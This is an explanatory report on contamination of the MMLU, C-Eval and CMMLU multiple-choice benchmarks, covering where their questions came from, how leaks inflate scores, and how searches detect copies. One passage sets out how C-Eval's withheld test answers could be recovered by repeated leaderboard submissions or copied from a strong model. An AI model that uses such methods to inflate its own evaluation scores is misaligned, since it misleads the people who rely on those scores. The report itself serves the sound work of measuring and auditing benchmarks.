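# Contamination of public multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU

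## How multiple-choice tests of language models work and what contamination is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts a very large collection of text well. One common way to find out what a model can do is to test it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring rule. Some of the most widely used benchmarks for general knowledge consist of four-option questions that their makers took mostly from the web and then published there. Models are also trained on text from the web, so a model's training data may include the questions, and perhaps the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and where it occurs, a high score may partly reflect memory of the test.

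### Three question sets and their scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an English benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected the questions for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They put 14,079 in the test split, which produces the reported score, and kept the rest for worked examples and tuning.

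*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chinese-language benchmark of 13,948 questions in 52 disciplines at four levels: middle school, high school, college and professional qualification. The test split contains 12,342 of the questions.

CMMLU is also in Chinese and has 11,528 questions in 67 subjects, 16 of which are specific to China. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to go beyond the standard exam syllabus, so they included subjects such as Chinese food culture and driving rules.

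All three benchmarks were hard for models when they appeared. Guessing gets 25%. On MMLU, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% and crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. Three years later, GPT-4 led on both Chinese benchmarks with scores around 70%. Models have since reached about 90% on all three. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports scores around that level for its recent base models (models not yet trained for conversation).

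| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version (2020) | 43.9 | – | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | – | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | 87.8 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (2026) | 88.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (2026) | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.8 |

(Figures are percentages. GPT-4 answered C-Eval without worked examples in the prompt; the other scores come from prompts with up to five.)

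The strongest models often have no published MMLU score. Agarwal and Jain (2026) reviewed published results in August 2026 for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. They found an MMLU score of 90.6% for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, but none for the four frontier models in their survey, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Developers have moved on to harder tests such as MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU on which Claude Opus 5 has already reached 91.6%.

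A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest anyone has observed. The highest observed score matters because a model may not be able to reach 100% honestly. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of CMMLU and estimated that about 2% of its questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, or no correct option. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

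Contamination matters more when a benchmark is saturated, because the gaps between models shrink to about a point, and a fairly modest leak can move a score by that much. Saturation is not itself evidence of contamination, since models may score high because they have learned the material.

### From question to score

Hendrycks and colleagues give this sample question from high school mathematics: how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B, and A is a trap for anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends.

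To ask a model this question, the tester writes a line naming the subject, adds up to five solved examples, then gives the question with its options and ends with "Answer:". The model continues the text, and testers usually score the continuation in one of two ways.

The tester can let the model write a response and then extract the chosen letter from it, as Huang and colleagues did for C-Eval using search patterns. This method works for any model that returns text, and it allows the model to reason before answering.

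Alternatively, the tester can compare the model's probabilities. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and took the highest as the model's choice. Commercial services do not always give access to these probabilities, so Li, Zhang and colleagues compared them only for the open models, and for GPT-4 and ChatGPT they read the letter the model wrote. The method is still in use, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on openly trained models, describes showing the model five solved examples and then taking the most likely letter as its answer.

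A less common variant ignores the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reports MMLU scores computed this way, using a version of the test split with 14,042 questions. Small differences in this count are normal and don't affect anything below.

Whichever rule applies, each question earns a full mark or nothing, and the score is the share of correct answers, sometimes calculated for each subject and then averaged. This matters for contamination because a slight preference for the correct answer earns the same mark as certainty. For example, if B is correct, a model that gives B a probability of 0.31 and the other three letters 0.23 each gets the full mark. A small effect from training on the question and its answer can therefore be enough, whereas a test that asked for a worked solution would require a much larger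 one.

### What counts as contamination

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The text it learns from is called the training corpus, and automated crawlers copy much of it from the web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, made up of web pages, code, mathematical text, long documents and other material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 45 trillion for a corpus that includes images. If an MMLU question with its options runs to about 100 tokens, the whole test split is roughly 1.4 million tokens. That is one part in 23 million of the smaller corpus, too little for anyone to find by browsing. After pretraining comes fine-tuning, on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples.

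Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close versions of them, in any of this data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, write the basic condition as an overlap between two sets:

$$D_{\text{train}} \cap D_{\text{test}} \neq \emptyset$$

Taken literally, the formula covers only exact copies, and much of the practical difficulty is deciding how close a version must be to count as contamination.

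Learning a subject from training data does not count as contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU to measure the knowledge that models pick up in pretraining, so a model that answers economics questions well because it has read a thousand economics textbooks is demonstrating what the test is meant to measure. A model may instead answer from having seen the same question followed by its answer letter, and the score does not distinguish between the two cases. A test question can also appear in the training corpus without leaving a usable trace in the model. Cheng and colleagues note that some researchers would not call this contamination, but this report uses the term whenever test and training data overlap and treats the size of any effect as a separate question.

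Most of the research also distinguishes question-only contamination, in which the question appears in the training data without its correct answer, from question-and-answer contamination, in which the two appear together. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, call these "input" and "input-and-label" contamination. They regard the second as generally more serious, since a model can memorise the pair directly, but hold that the question alone may still give some advantage. How it would do so is less obvious, because familiarity with the wording makes the question easier to predict but does not by itself favour one option over another.

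### How questions get in

Benchmark questions can enter training data through the exams they came from. MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU took most of their questions from practice papers, mock exams and similar material that was already in circulation, much of it openly available. A developer who carefully blocks the benchmark file can therefore still train on a good part of its content if a crawler copies the exam pages. How much the answers help depends on the layout. A site may print the solution under each question, or it may put a key on the last page, as a column of numbers and letters that a model would have to connect with questions many pages back.

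Anyone who wants to run the test needs the benchmark file, and people copy it into their own projects. C-Eval's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists about 13,900 rows and 36,900 downloads. Copies of this file contain the test questions without their answers, because C-Eval's makers withhold them. The MMLU and CMMLU files include the answers.

Test questions can also enter training data through text written about them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the routes. A good write-up quotes the question, names the right option and explains why the others are wrong, which makes it close to ideal material for training a model to pass the test. Research papers are another route, since they print sample questions with answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a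 corpus that prioritizes scientific papers and technical reports.

Translated and paraphrased test questions are harder to detect than exact copies. The usual method is to search a corpus for runs of words identical to those in the test, and a translated question has almost none. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models trained on translated test sets scored higher on the English originals without having seen them, and existing detection methods missed the contamination.

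Test questions can also enter through fine-tuning. Many fine-tuning sets consist of questions with good answers, and exam questions are a convenient source. Because such a set is far smaller than a pretraining corpus, each item in it probably has more influence. Text written by other models can introduce test questions during pretraining or fine-tuning. If a developer asks an existing model for exam-style practice material and that model has memorised part of MMLU, its output may include MMLU questions. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 filter mass-produced machine text out of their web data, but they say they do this because models trained on model output tend to degrade. Such a filter would not necessarily remove a single well-written exam question.

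Testing a model can itself leak the test questions. Cheng and colleagues describe contamination after release, where people type test questions into a model and so expose them to its operator. If the operator later trains the next version on those conversations, its training data will include the test questions.

Finally, someone may add the questions to the training data on purpose to raise a score, and to outsiders this can look the same as an accidental leak. Cheng and colleagues report that direct fine-tuning on benchmark data is relatively uncommon in industry, where developers care about performance on other tasks, and that academic researchers do it openly to create contaminated models for experiments.

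### Why this format leaks easily

Almost any published test can leak, but multiple-choice exam questions leak unusually easily, partly because they are short and self-contained. Someone can paste a complete forty-word question into a forum, a flashcard deck or a slide, which is harder to do with a test that involves repairing a large software project.

The wrong options are copied along with the question, and they can be distinctive. In the counting question above, 75 is a natural mistake, but no obvious mistake leads to 22 or 23. A page that has this question with the same four numbers is almost certainly a copy of the item, and a model trained on that page has a specific pattern to recognise. Other questions have less distinctive options. One of C-Eval's sample questions asks what follows when a Lorenz curve, which plots how income is shared out, bows further towards the horizontal axis.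 Its options are the four combinations of a larger or smaller Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) with more or less equal income, and anyone writing a question on the topic might produce the same four.

The answer key never changes, so every copy of a question in each year's web crawl reinforces the same association between the question and its answer. Where the official key is wrong, the copies reinforce the error, and a model that has memorised it gets a mark that a well-informed model would lose by answering correctly.

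Choosing one of four letters takes two bits of information, so the answer key to MMLU's 14,079 test questions takes 28,158 bits, about 3.5 kilobytes, or less than two pages of plain text. A neural network needs more space than this, because it does not store letters that compactly and must also tell the questions apart. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has enough capacity to memorise the whole test. Even at half a byte each, its 1.6 trillion parameters occupy 800 gigabytes, more than 200 million times the size of the key.

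### How much a leak adds to a score

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions it would get right with no leak. Let *c* be the share of test questions that are contaminated, and *m* the share of those that the model has memorised. It gets all the memorised questions right and scores *a* on the others, which gives

$$\text{observed score} = cm + (1 - cm)\,a = a + cm\,(1 - a)$$

The factor (1 − *a*) is there because memory only helps on questions the model would otherwise have missed.

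Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and *c* is 29%, roughly the share of MMLU test questions that Li, Guerin and Lin found on archived web pages. If the model has memorised half of those questions, a figure chosen only for illustration, then *cm* is 0.145 and the observed score is 0.70 + 0.145 × 0.30, or about 74.4%, a little over four points above the true accuracy.

Is that a lot? The natural comparison is with sampling error, the amount by which a score would wobble if the test had happened to include different questions of the same kind. For a score *s* on *n* questions the standard error is

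$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

which for 70% on 14,079 questions comes to about 0.4 points. The gain from the leak is some eleven times larger. (Akhtar and colleagues put the square root of *n* in place of *n* in their saturation index, so that huge test sets do not dominate it. That would give about 4 points here, but it is a device for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes and does not estimate the error on this one.) Error bars give no protection against contamination in any case. More questions shrink the sampling error, while the leak shifts the score by the same amount however long the test is, provided the same share has leaked.

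The gain from a leak falls as models improve. At a true accuracy of 90%, the same leak adds only 1.45 points, but that is more than the gaps between DeepSeek's two V4 base models in the table, which are 1.4 points on MMLU, 1.0 on C-Eval and 0.4 on CMMLU. If both models had memorised the same share of the test, their order would stay the same and the gap would narrow slightly. If only one had, the leak could account for the whole difference. We can't tell from the scores alone which is the case.

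The calculation assumes that memorised questions are as hard as the rest, but they may well be easier. Questions that appear on many web pages tend to concern widely covered topics, and a model would probably have got more of those right anyway. If its true accuracy on the memorised questions were 90% instead of 70%, the gain would drop from 4.35 points to 1.45. The memorised questions could also be harder, since people post the questions they find difficult. If true accuracy on them were 50%, the gain would be 7.25 points. The formula also treats each question as either fully memorised or not memorised at all, so it leaves out faint preferences that tip the choice between letters and any help from seeing a question without its answer.

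## Where the questions in MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU came from and how they were published

Outsiders can rarely measure how many test questions a model's training data contains, or how many of them the model has memorised. But the documentation for all three benchmarks describes where the questions came from and what was released. It shows whether the questions were on the web before the benchmark existed and whether anyone can now download them with the answers.

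### MMLU: practice questions from the open web

Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate and undergraduate students collect MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. The students took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (an admissions test for American graduate schools) and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, along with questions for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. The Professional Psychology questions come from free practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam. Some of the moral questions come from ETHICS, an earlier dataset by several of the same researchers.

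Few questions were available for some subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues counted fewer than 5,000 for the multistate bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. They took law questions for MMLU, then collected about 2,000 more to see whether training on these would improve a model's performance. It helped very little. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, reached only 32.8% on Professional Law after training on them, and 36.1% after further training on 1.6 million summaries of court cases.

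This result fits the benchmark's assumption that models would learn law or medicine from ordinary text and that exam questions would be new to them. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a model could not exploit quirks in how people write such questions, because the test's format differs from that of pretraining text. That argument holds only while pretraining text contains few four-option questions with their answers.

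Anyone can download the whole MMLU test as a single archive under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to a copy of its description on Hugging Face, the archive contains the development, validation and test questions, plus multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks that developers can use for fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the archive for that training material also gets the test.

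Hendrycks and colleagues promised to publish a list of their sources so that later developers could keep those pages out of training data. In *Is data leakage of MMLU possible?*, a Hugging Face user mentions a "contaminated links" file that would serve this purpose. The user searched for an MMLU question about Lewis acids, found many pages containing it, and checked one of them against the file, which did not list it. The user checked only one page, but any fixed list will miss some pages because people keep posting the questions in new places.

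### MMLU's own check for memorised questions

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had memorised their questions. They expected a memorised question to have two signs: the model would find its wording unusually predictable, and it would answer correctly. They measured predictability by log-probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text, averaged over the question's tokens:

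$$\ell(q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the question, excluding its answer, and *p* is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The result is never above zero, and it is closer to zero when the model gives the tokens higher probabilities.

They then compared the average log-probability of the questions in each of the 57 subjects with GPT-3's accuracy in that subject. Subjects with more predictable questions tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of *r* = −0.43 when GPT-3 was given only the question and −0.56 when it was first given solved examples. If memorisation were driving the scores, the correlation should have been positive. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions, although it had been trained on related text from Wikipedia.

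(The appendix is confusing on this point. Its main text describes the result in terms of entropy, which is high when text is hard to predict, and states that accuracy and entropy are not positively correlated. With the figures in the chart's caption, they would be. The conclusion follows only if the caption is right, so the main text is probably a slip.)

A correlation of −0.43 across 57 subjects is too strong to be chance, but it may have little to do with memory. Some subjects have fluent, repetitive questions that are hard to answer. In Moral Scenarios, for example, every question opens with the same instruction, so a model that has just seen five of them can predict much of the sixth. GPT-3 did especially badly on that subject. This may partly explain why the correlation was more negative with solved examples.

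Differences of this kind between subjects would also hide a modest amount of memorisation, so the check is decent evidence against wholesale memorisation but weak evidence against anything less. Suppose GPT-3 had memorised 5% of the questions in a subject where it would otherwise have scored 44%. By the formula in the previous section, its score would rise by 0.05 × 0.56, or 2.8 points. Nobody could spot that rise among its actual scores, which ran from 26% in College Chemistry to 69% in US Foreign Policy.

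It also applies only to GPT-3. OpenAI published that model in May 2020, and MMLU's GitHub repository dates from September 2020, so GPT-3's training data could have included the questions only from places where they had already appeared. The training data of later models could also have included the benchmark file, copies of it and discussions of its questions. Later models also train on far more text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the corpus for DeepSeek-V4 contains more than 32 trillion.

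Another reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave for confidence was that most of their questions came from PDFs or websites that put questions and answers on separate pages. This was an obstacle for GPT-3, which processed text in stretches of 2,048 tokens, enough for about twenty MMLU questions. In a long exam, the answer key would usually fall outside the stretch that contained the question. Many current models train on stretches long enough to hold a whole exam and its key.

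The students who compiled MMLU had to match each question with its answer, but the published file has the two side by side, so no one else has to match them. Some websites never separated them or no longer do. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, identifies an educational website with much of MMLU's Electrical Engineering subset, including answers and explanations. When Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU test questions, the results contained the correct answer for 25.3% of them.

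### C-Eval: mock exams, local exams and licensed questions

Huang and colleagues considered contamination when they chose the questions for C-Eval. China's national exams, such as the Gaokao (the university entrance exam), circulate widely online, and the researchers expected crawlers to pick them up. An earlier benchmark had used the exact questions from official national exams. C-Eval's questions instead come from mock exams and small local exams, such as those that individual high schools put online.

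They also preferred PDF and Word files to web pages, because they expected crawled text to be less likely to contain questions that were hard to extract. They extracted the text from these files, separated each question from its options, and converted much of the mathematics by hand into LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas.

Most of C-Eval's 13,948 questions were freely available online. The main source was mock exams that anyone could download, and some of the college questions were past exam questions from leading universities that students had shared publicly. The exception was a set of about 2,000 mock questions for the national graduate entrance exam, which Huang and colleagues obtained with permission from a website called Weipu. These questions make up about 14% of the benchmark, or nearly a third of its 6,249 college-level questions if all of them are in that group.

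Those 2,000 questions were probably the best protected in the three benchmarks until C-Eval published them in 2023. Their test answers remained private, but the questions became as easy to copy as the rest.

Huang and colleagues also changed some of the questions so that every question had exactly four options. They discarded questions with fewer and randomly removed wrong options from questions with more. If a source question had five options and the correct one was D, removing B would make the correct answer C. A model that had memorised the letter would then answer wrongly, while one that had memorised the text of the answer would still answer correctly. Most of the source questions already had four options, so the change protects only a few.

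The precautions did not keep the questions off crawled pages. Li, Guo, Guerin and Lin found 45.8% of C-Eval's validation questions on archived web pages, a higher share than for MMLU's test split. Most of the questions they found appeared with the answer. Using a PDF helps only if no web page has the same question and no developer extracts text from PDFs. Developers now have good reason to extract it, since many of the scientific papers and technical reports they want for training are PDFs.

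### What withholding C-Eval's answers protects

Huang and colleagues released the answers to C-Eval's 260 development and 1,346 validation questions but withheld the answers to its 12,342 test questions. They said they did this because of contamination, since web crawling might unintentionally bring the benchmark into pretraining data.

To get a C-Eval test score, a developer runs the model on the published questions, saves its answer letters in a file and uploads it to the C-Eval submission page. The server calculates the accuracy in a second or two and can break it down by subject. Each user can submit up to five times a day and choose whether to put the result on the public leaderboard.

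This arrangement does prevent a crawler that copies C-Eval's test file from accidentally collecting the answers, so any contamination from that file is limited to the questions. A crawler that copies MMLU's test file collects the answer key as well.

But even if Huang and colleagues never publish the C-Eval test answers, a model can learn them by training on the original mock exams, most of which have a key so that students can check their work.

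A strong model can also produce most of the answer key. When C-Eval appeared, GPT-4 got about a third of the questions wrong, so its answers would have made a poor key. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scores 93.1%. If a developer trained a much weaker model to memorise the answers of a model that strong, the weaker model would also score about 93%. It could not score higher this way, because it would copy the stronger model's mistakes, though a majority vote among several strong models might give a better key. This could also happen by accident, if people post a model's solutions to exam questions as study material and crawlers copy them.

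The submission server also leaks some information about the answers. Suppose a developer submits "A" for every question, then changes one answer in each of the 52 subjects to "B" and submits again. If a subject's accuracy rises, the correct answer to that question is B, and if it falls, the correct answer is A. If it stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more submission settles which. The test split has about 237 questions per subject, so at two submissions per question, recovering the whole key for a subject of average size would take 474 submissions, or about three months at five a day. A strong model can produce nearly the same key in much less time, so few people would go to this trouble.

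Many C-Eval scores come from the validation questions rather than the test questions, whose answers are withheld. On the C-Eval GitHub page (2023), Huang and colleagues give validation results for reference and describe them as close to the test results. Without solved examples, GPT-4 scored 66.7% on validation and 66.4% on the test, while Claude-v1.3 differed more, with 52.1% and 48.5%. The page also explains how to run the validation questions through a popular testing program without uploading anything. EvalScope, another testing toolkit, uses the 1,346 validation questions by default.

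The validation answers are public, so a score from one of these tools is no better protected against contamination than an MMLU score. It is also less precise, because the validation split has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU's test split. Withholding the test answers protects a C-Eval score only if the developer used the test split, so readers need to know which split a reported score comes from.

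### Whether the test answers are still withheld

The C-Eval dataset on Hugging Face changed on 27 July 2025, and the listing does not describe the change. The change may have added the test answers. However, in November 2025 C-Eval's GitHub page still stated that the test labels were not public and that users had to submit their results, and the submission page still had working instructions.

By June 2026 the front page of the C-Eval website no longer mentioned a leaderboard or submissions. It linked to Hugging Face for the data and to GitHub for instructions. EvalScope was still using the validation split that month, which suggests that the answers to the test split, which is nine times larger, had not been released, although toolkits do not always keep up with changes in a dataset.

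The test answers were therefore almost certainly private in late 2025, and they probably still are. It is less certain that the server still scores submissions, since a project can stop running a leaderboard without releasing the answers. If it has stopped, outside developers have no official way to get a test score, and even more of the published C-Eval results will come from the validation questions.

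### CMMLU: similar sources, with the answers published

Li, Zhang and colleagues built CMMLU at about the same time as C-Eval and took similar precautions in choosing questions. They paid four annotators with at least an undergraduate education 50 yuan an hour to collect questions and answers. The annotators looked for mock exams, questions from quiz shows and material that was not publicly available. More than 80% of the data came from PDFs, which were converted to text by optical character recognition. Li, Zhang and colleagues expected this to make the questions less likely to appear in training data.

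Collection took around 250 hours. If that is the total for all four annotators, each question took about 78 seconds. If each annotator worked 250 hours, each question took about five minutes. At either pace, they were mostly copying existing questions, which is consistent with the paper's description of the work.

It is unclear how much of CMMLU's material was non-public. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the sources as freely available, then mention an effort to find non-public material, and later state that all the data came from public resources that permit redistribution. Some of it may have been public but hard to find, such as a scanned exam that no search engine had indexed. Such material would have had some protection from crawlers in 2023, but much less than C-Eval's permission-only questions had before their release.

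The CMMLU paper gives the number of questions as 11,528 in its text but 11,582 in its table of the test split. The table's subject groups add up to 11,582, and EvalScope's *C-MMLU* lists the same number, so the lower figure probably has two digits swapped. Five development questions in each of the 67 subjects would bring the full set to 11,917.

CMMLU differs most from C-Eval in how its makers released it. Li, Zhang and colleagues made all the data public, including the answers, and presented this as an advantage over other Chinese benchmarks because anyone could test a model freely and conveniently. Each row of the data, as shown on their GitHub page, has the question, its four options and the correct letter, separated by commas. A crawler that copies the file therefore collects each question and its answer on the same line, which is enough for question-and-answer contamination.

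They acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that no open benchmark can completely avoid models that have trained on the test set. Since 16 December 2023, they have also checked models that are not yet publicly available for contamination before adding them to the leaderboard. They do not explain on the GitHub page how they check. The rule does not cover publicly available models, which anyone can examine.

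Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared their questions with C-Eval's. They put each question's options in a standard order, removed the punctuation and looked for exact matches. CMMLU shared 74 questions with C-Eval and another 158 with M3KE, a third Chinese exam benchmark. The researchers treat this overlap, around 1% of the data, as small, and it is small for comparing models. But CMMLU publishes its answers and C-Eval does not. If the 74 shared questions are spread evenly over C-Eval's splits, CMMLU has published the answers to about 65 questions in C-Eval's test split, or only about half a percent of it. C-Eval's makers had no way to prevent this, because the CMMLU team worked independently.

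### ExamQA: Chinese exam questions as training data

Chinese exam questions were used as training material before C-Eval or CMMLU existed. In *Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2021) built ExamQA, a dataset of 638,436 multiple-choice questions in Chinese with answers. They took the questions from freely accessible exams, including mock exams, and removed duplicates. ExamQA is about 46 times the size of C-Eval. It covers at least 48 of the 62 main subjects in China's national classification, and the questions have four options on average.

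Yu and colleagues wanted to improve reading comprehension, a task in which a model answers questions about a passage. Exam questions usually have no passage, so they made one for each by entering the question into a search engine and joining the short extracts on the first page of results. They then trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa on these examples together with C³, a set of reading-comprehension questions from language exams.

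Adding ExamQA raised the model's accuracy on C³ from 73.4% to 75.6%. Yu and colleagues then raised it to 78.5% by training further models on the predictions of earlier ones. Exam questions improved a model on a different kind of test, so developers had good reason to train on them even if they weren't considering C-Eval or CMMLU.

The search results also show how widely the questions had already spread. Yu and colleagues expected many extracts to repeat the exam question rather than give useful background, so they discarded any extract that contained more than one of the answer options. Their examples of the remaining extracts include a July 2014 forum post asking for the answer to a question about Milton Friedman and monetary policy, and part of a worked solution that gives the correct letter for a numbered exam question. People were evidently posting such questions, sometimes with the answers,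 years before anyone put them in a benchmark.

How many C-Eval and CMMLU questions might be in a collection like this? The 74 questions they share allow a very rough estimate, by the method ecologists use to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If both teams had drawn at random from one pool of *N* questions, then

$$N \approx \frac{13{,}948 \times 11{,}582}{74} \approx 2.2 \text{ million}$$

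ExamQA would be about 29% of a pool that size. If it were also drawn at random, it would contain about 29% of each benchmark's questions, which for C-Eval is roughly 4,000.

The real draws were not random. Popular questions are easier for everyone to find, so the true pool would be larger than the estimate. ExamQA may also include many national exam questions, which C-Eval avoided, and that would reduce the overlap. But exact matching misses questions worded slightly differently, so the two benchmarks probably share more than 74 questions. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but it suggests that a large collection of Chinese exam questions would contain hundreds or thousands of test questions.

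ExamQA does not show that any particular model trained on C-Eval or CMMLU questions. To show that, someone would have to know that the model's developer used ExamQA or a similar collection, and then compare the collection's questions directly with those in the benchmarks.

### Release terms and copies

C-Eval and CMMLU use a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, bars commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the same terms. MMLU uses the MIT licence, which is much less restrictive. A licence may matter to a company that checks a dataset's terms before training on it, but it does not stop a crawler from copying the file.

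None of the three projects mentions a canary string, a unique random string that developers can use to find benchmark files and filter them out of training data. Without one, a developer who wants to remove these benchmarks has to search for the text of the questions or block the addresses of known copies.

There are many copies of these benchmarks to block, and they would remain even if the original makers took down their files. Bud Ecosystem's *MMLU* is a mirror arranged for OpenCompass, a testing toolkit. OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU's test split into 14 languages, according to AlphaNeural, a directory of models and datasets. A user uploaded *ceval-exam* (2023), a copy of C-Eval, to Hugging Face within weeks of the benchmark's release. Another user has posted a copy of the CMMLU data that Li, Zhang and colleagues released, and EvalScope has its own copies of both Chinese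 benchmarks.

| | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Free practice exams, course questions and questions for textbook readers | Mock and local exams, mostly PDF or Word files; about 2,000 questions used by permission | Mock exams, quiz shows and other material; over 80% from PDFs |
| Test answers public? | Yes | No, as of November 2025; validation answers are public | Yes |
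| Data licence | MIT | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Canary string | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Examples of copies online | Bud Ecosystem mirror; OpenAI translations into 14 languages | User copy from June 2023; EvalScope copy | User copy; EvalScope copy |

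## Searches of training text for the test questions

The most direct way to find contamination is to search a model's training corpus for the test questions. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a copy, because people who repost exam questions often change a word, drop a comma or leave out an option.

### How a search matches a question to a corpus

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, found one of MMLU's questions on a website in a 2025 crawl. The question is about the likely result of extending a firm's credit period from 30 to 60 days "in response to a similar action taken ...". The website had the same 25-word stem (the question without its options), the same four options and the correct answer.

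Any sensible rule would match that copy. A good rule would also match a copy in which someone has changed "similar" to "comparable", but it would not match an article on price cuts that happens to include the twelve-word phrase about competitors.

The strictest rule counts a match only if the whole stem appears in the training text, character for character. Developers usually search for pieces of the question instead, but they use pieces of different lengths and require different numbers of matches. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of up to 13 words (n-grams) and treated a single match as contamination. For PaLM, Google required matches for 70% of a question's 8-word runs. For GPT-4, OpenAI switched to removing all spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character pieces of each question, and counting a match if any of them appeared in the training text (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

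Xu and colleagues take a 50-character piece of a question starting at each word. They call the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appear in the corpus, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% do. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta applies the same thresholds to the share of a question's tokens that fall within runs of more than ten tokens that also appear in the training data. A run can include up to four mismatches, but none in its first ten tokens or at its end.

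| Rule | Copy with one word changed | Article on price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stem | Missed | No match |
| Any 13-word run (GPT-3) | Match | No match |
| 70% of 8-word runs (PaLM) | 56%, missed | 28%, no match |
| Any of three random 50-character pieces (GPT-4) | 23% chance of a match | 14% chance of a match |
| 80% of 50-character pieces (Xu and colleagues) | 31%, suspicious | 19%, clean |
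| 80% of tokens, with mismatches allowed (*Llama 2*) | 100%, dirty | 48%, partial match |

(These figures are for the stem alone and treat each word as one token.)

Only the 13-word rule and Llama 2's rule classify both pages correctly, and the 13-word rule does so by luck. The changed word is the fourteenth, so the first thirteen still match. If someone had changed the thirteenth word instead, the longest match would have been twelve words and the rule would have missed the copy.

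*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compares four rules for identifying contaminated questions on 13 benchmarks, including MMLU. It judges each rule by its estimated performance gain, a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the questions the rule marks as clean. Searches for runs longer than 8 tokens missed copies that affected scores. Counting only the longest match in each question also helped, because several short matches may come from unrelated pages. For example, one web page with the standard opening of MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions produces a partial match for all of them. But a rule that happened to mark easy questions as contaminated would also show a large gain, even if the model had memorised nothing.

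Searching for runs of words will not find a thorough paraphrase, such as a page that asks what happens when a firm gives customers two months to pay instead of one because every rival has done so. An embedding search could find it. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the searcher measures how similar two lists are. But this method can produce a different kind of false match. A question about cutting the credit period from 60 days to 30 would probably score as very similar, although its answer is the opposite.

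Some developers now combine the two approaches. *IronLLM* (2026) describes searching pretraining text for 5-word runs, giving more weight to rare ones, and searching fine-tuning data with embeddings. A fine-tuning passage counts as contaminated only if it has the same meaning as a benchmark question and tests the same thing.

### OpenAI's check on GPT-4

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people as well as on the standard benchmarks. For each exam, OpenAI removed the questions that matched the pretraining data and recalculated the score. Most of the changes were small, some up and some down, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

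The result for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. The search matched 39% of its questions. GPT-4 answered 64% of those correctly and 84% of the rest, so removing the matched questions raised its score. If GPT-4 gained anything from having seen the matched questions, their greater difficulty outweighed the gain.

For MMLU, OpenAI checked 1,000 random questions and estimated that about 0.6% were contaminated. It did not calculate a score without them. Other searches have found far more MMLU questions in web text. OpenAI's crude search method can't fully explain the difference, since even if it had missed nine in ten copies, the true rate would be only 6%. OpenAI may have filtered MMLU out of the training data beforehand, as it did with the validation questions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It published no details of how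 it built the dataset, so outsiders can't check whether it did this.

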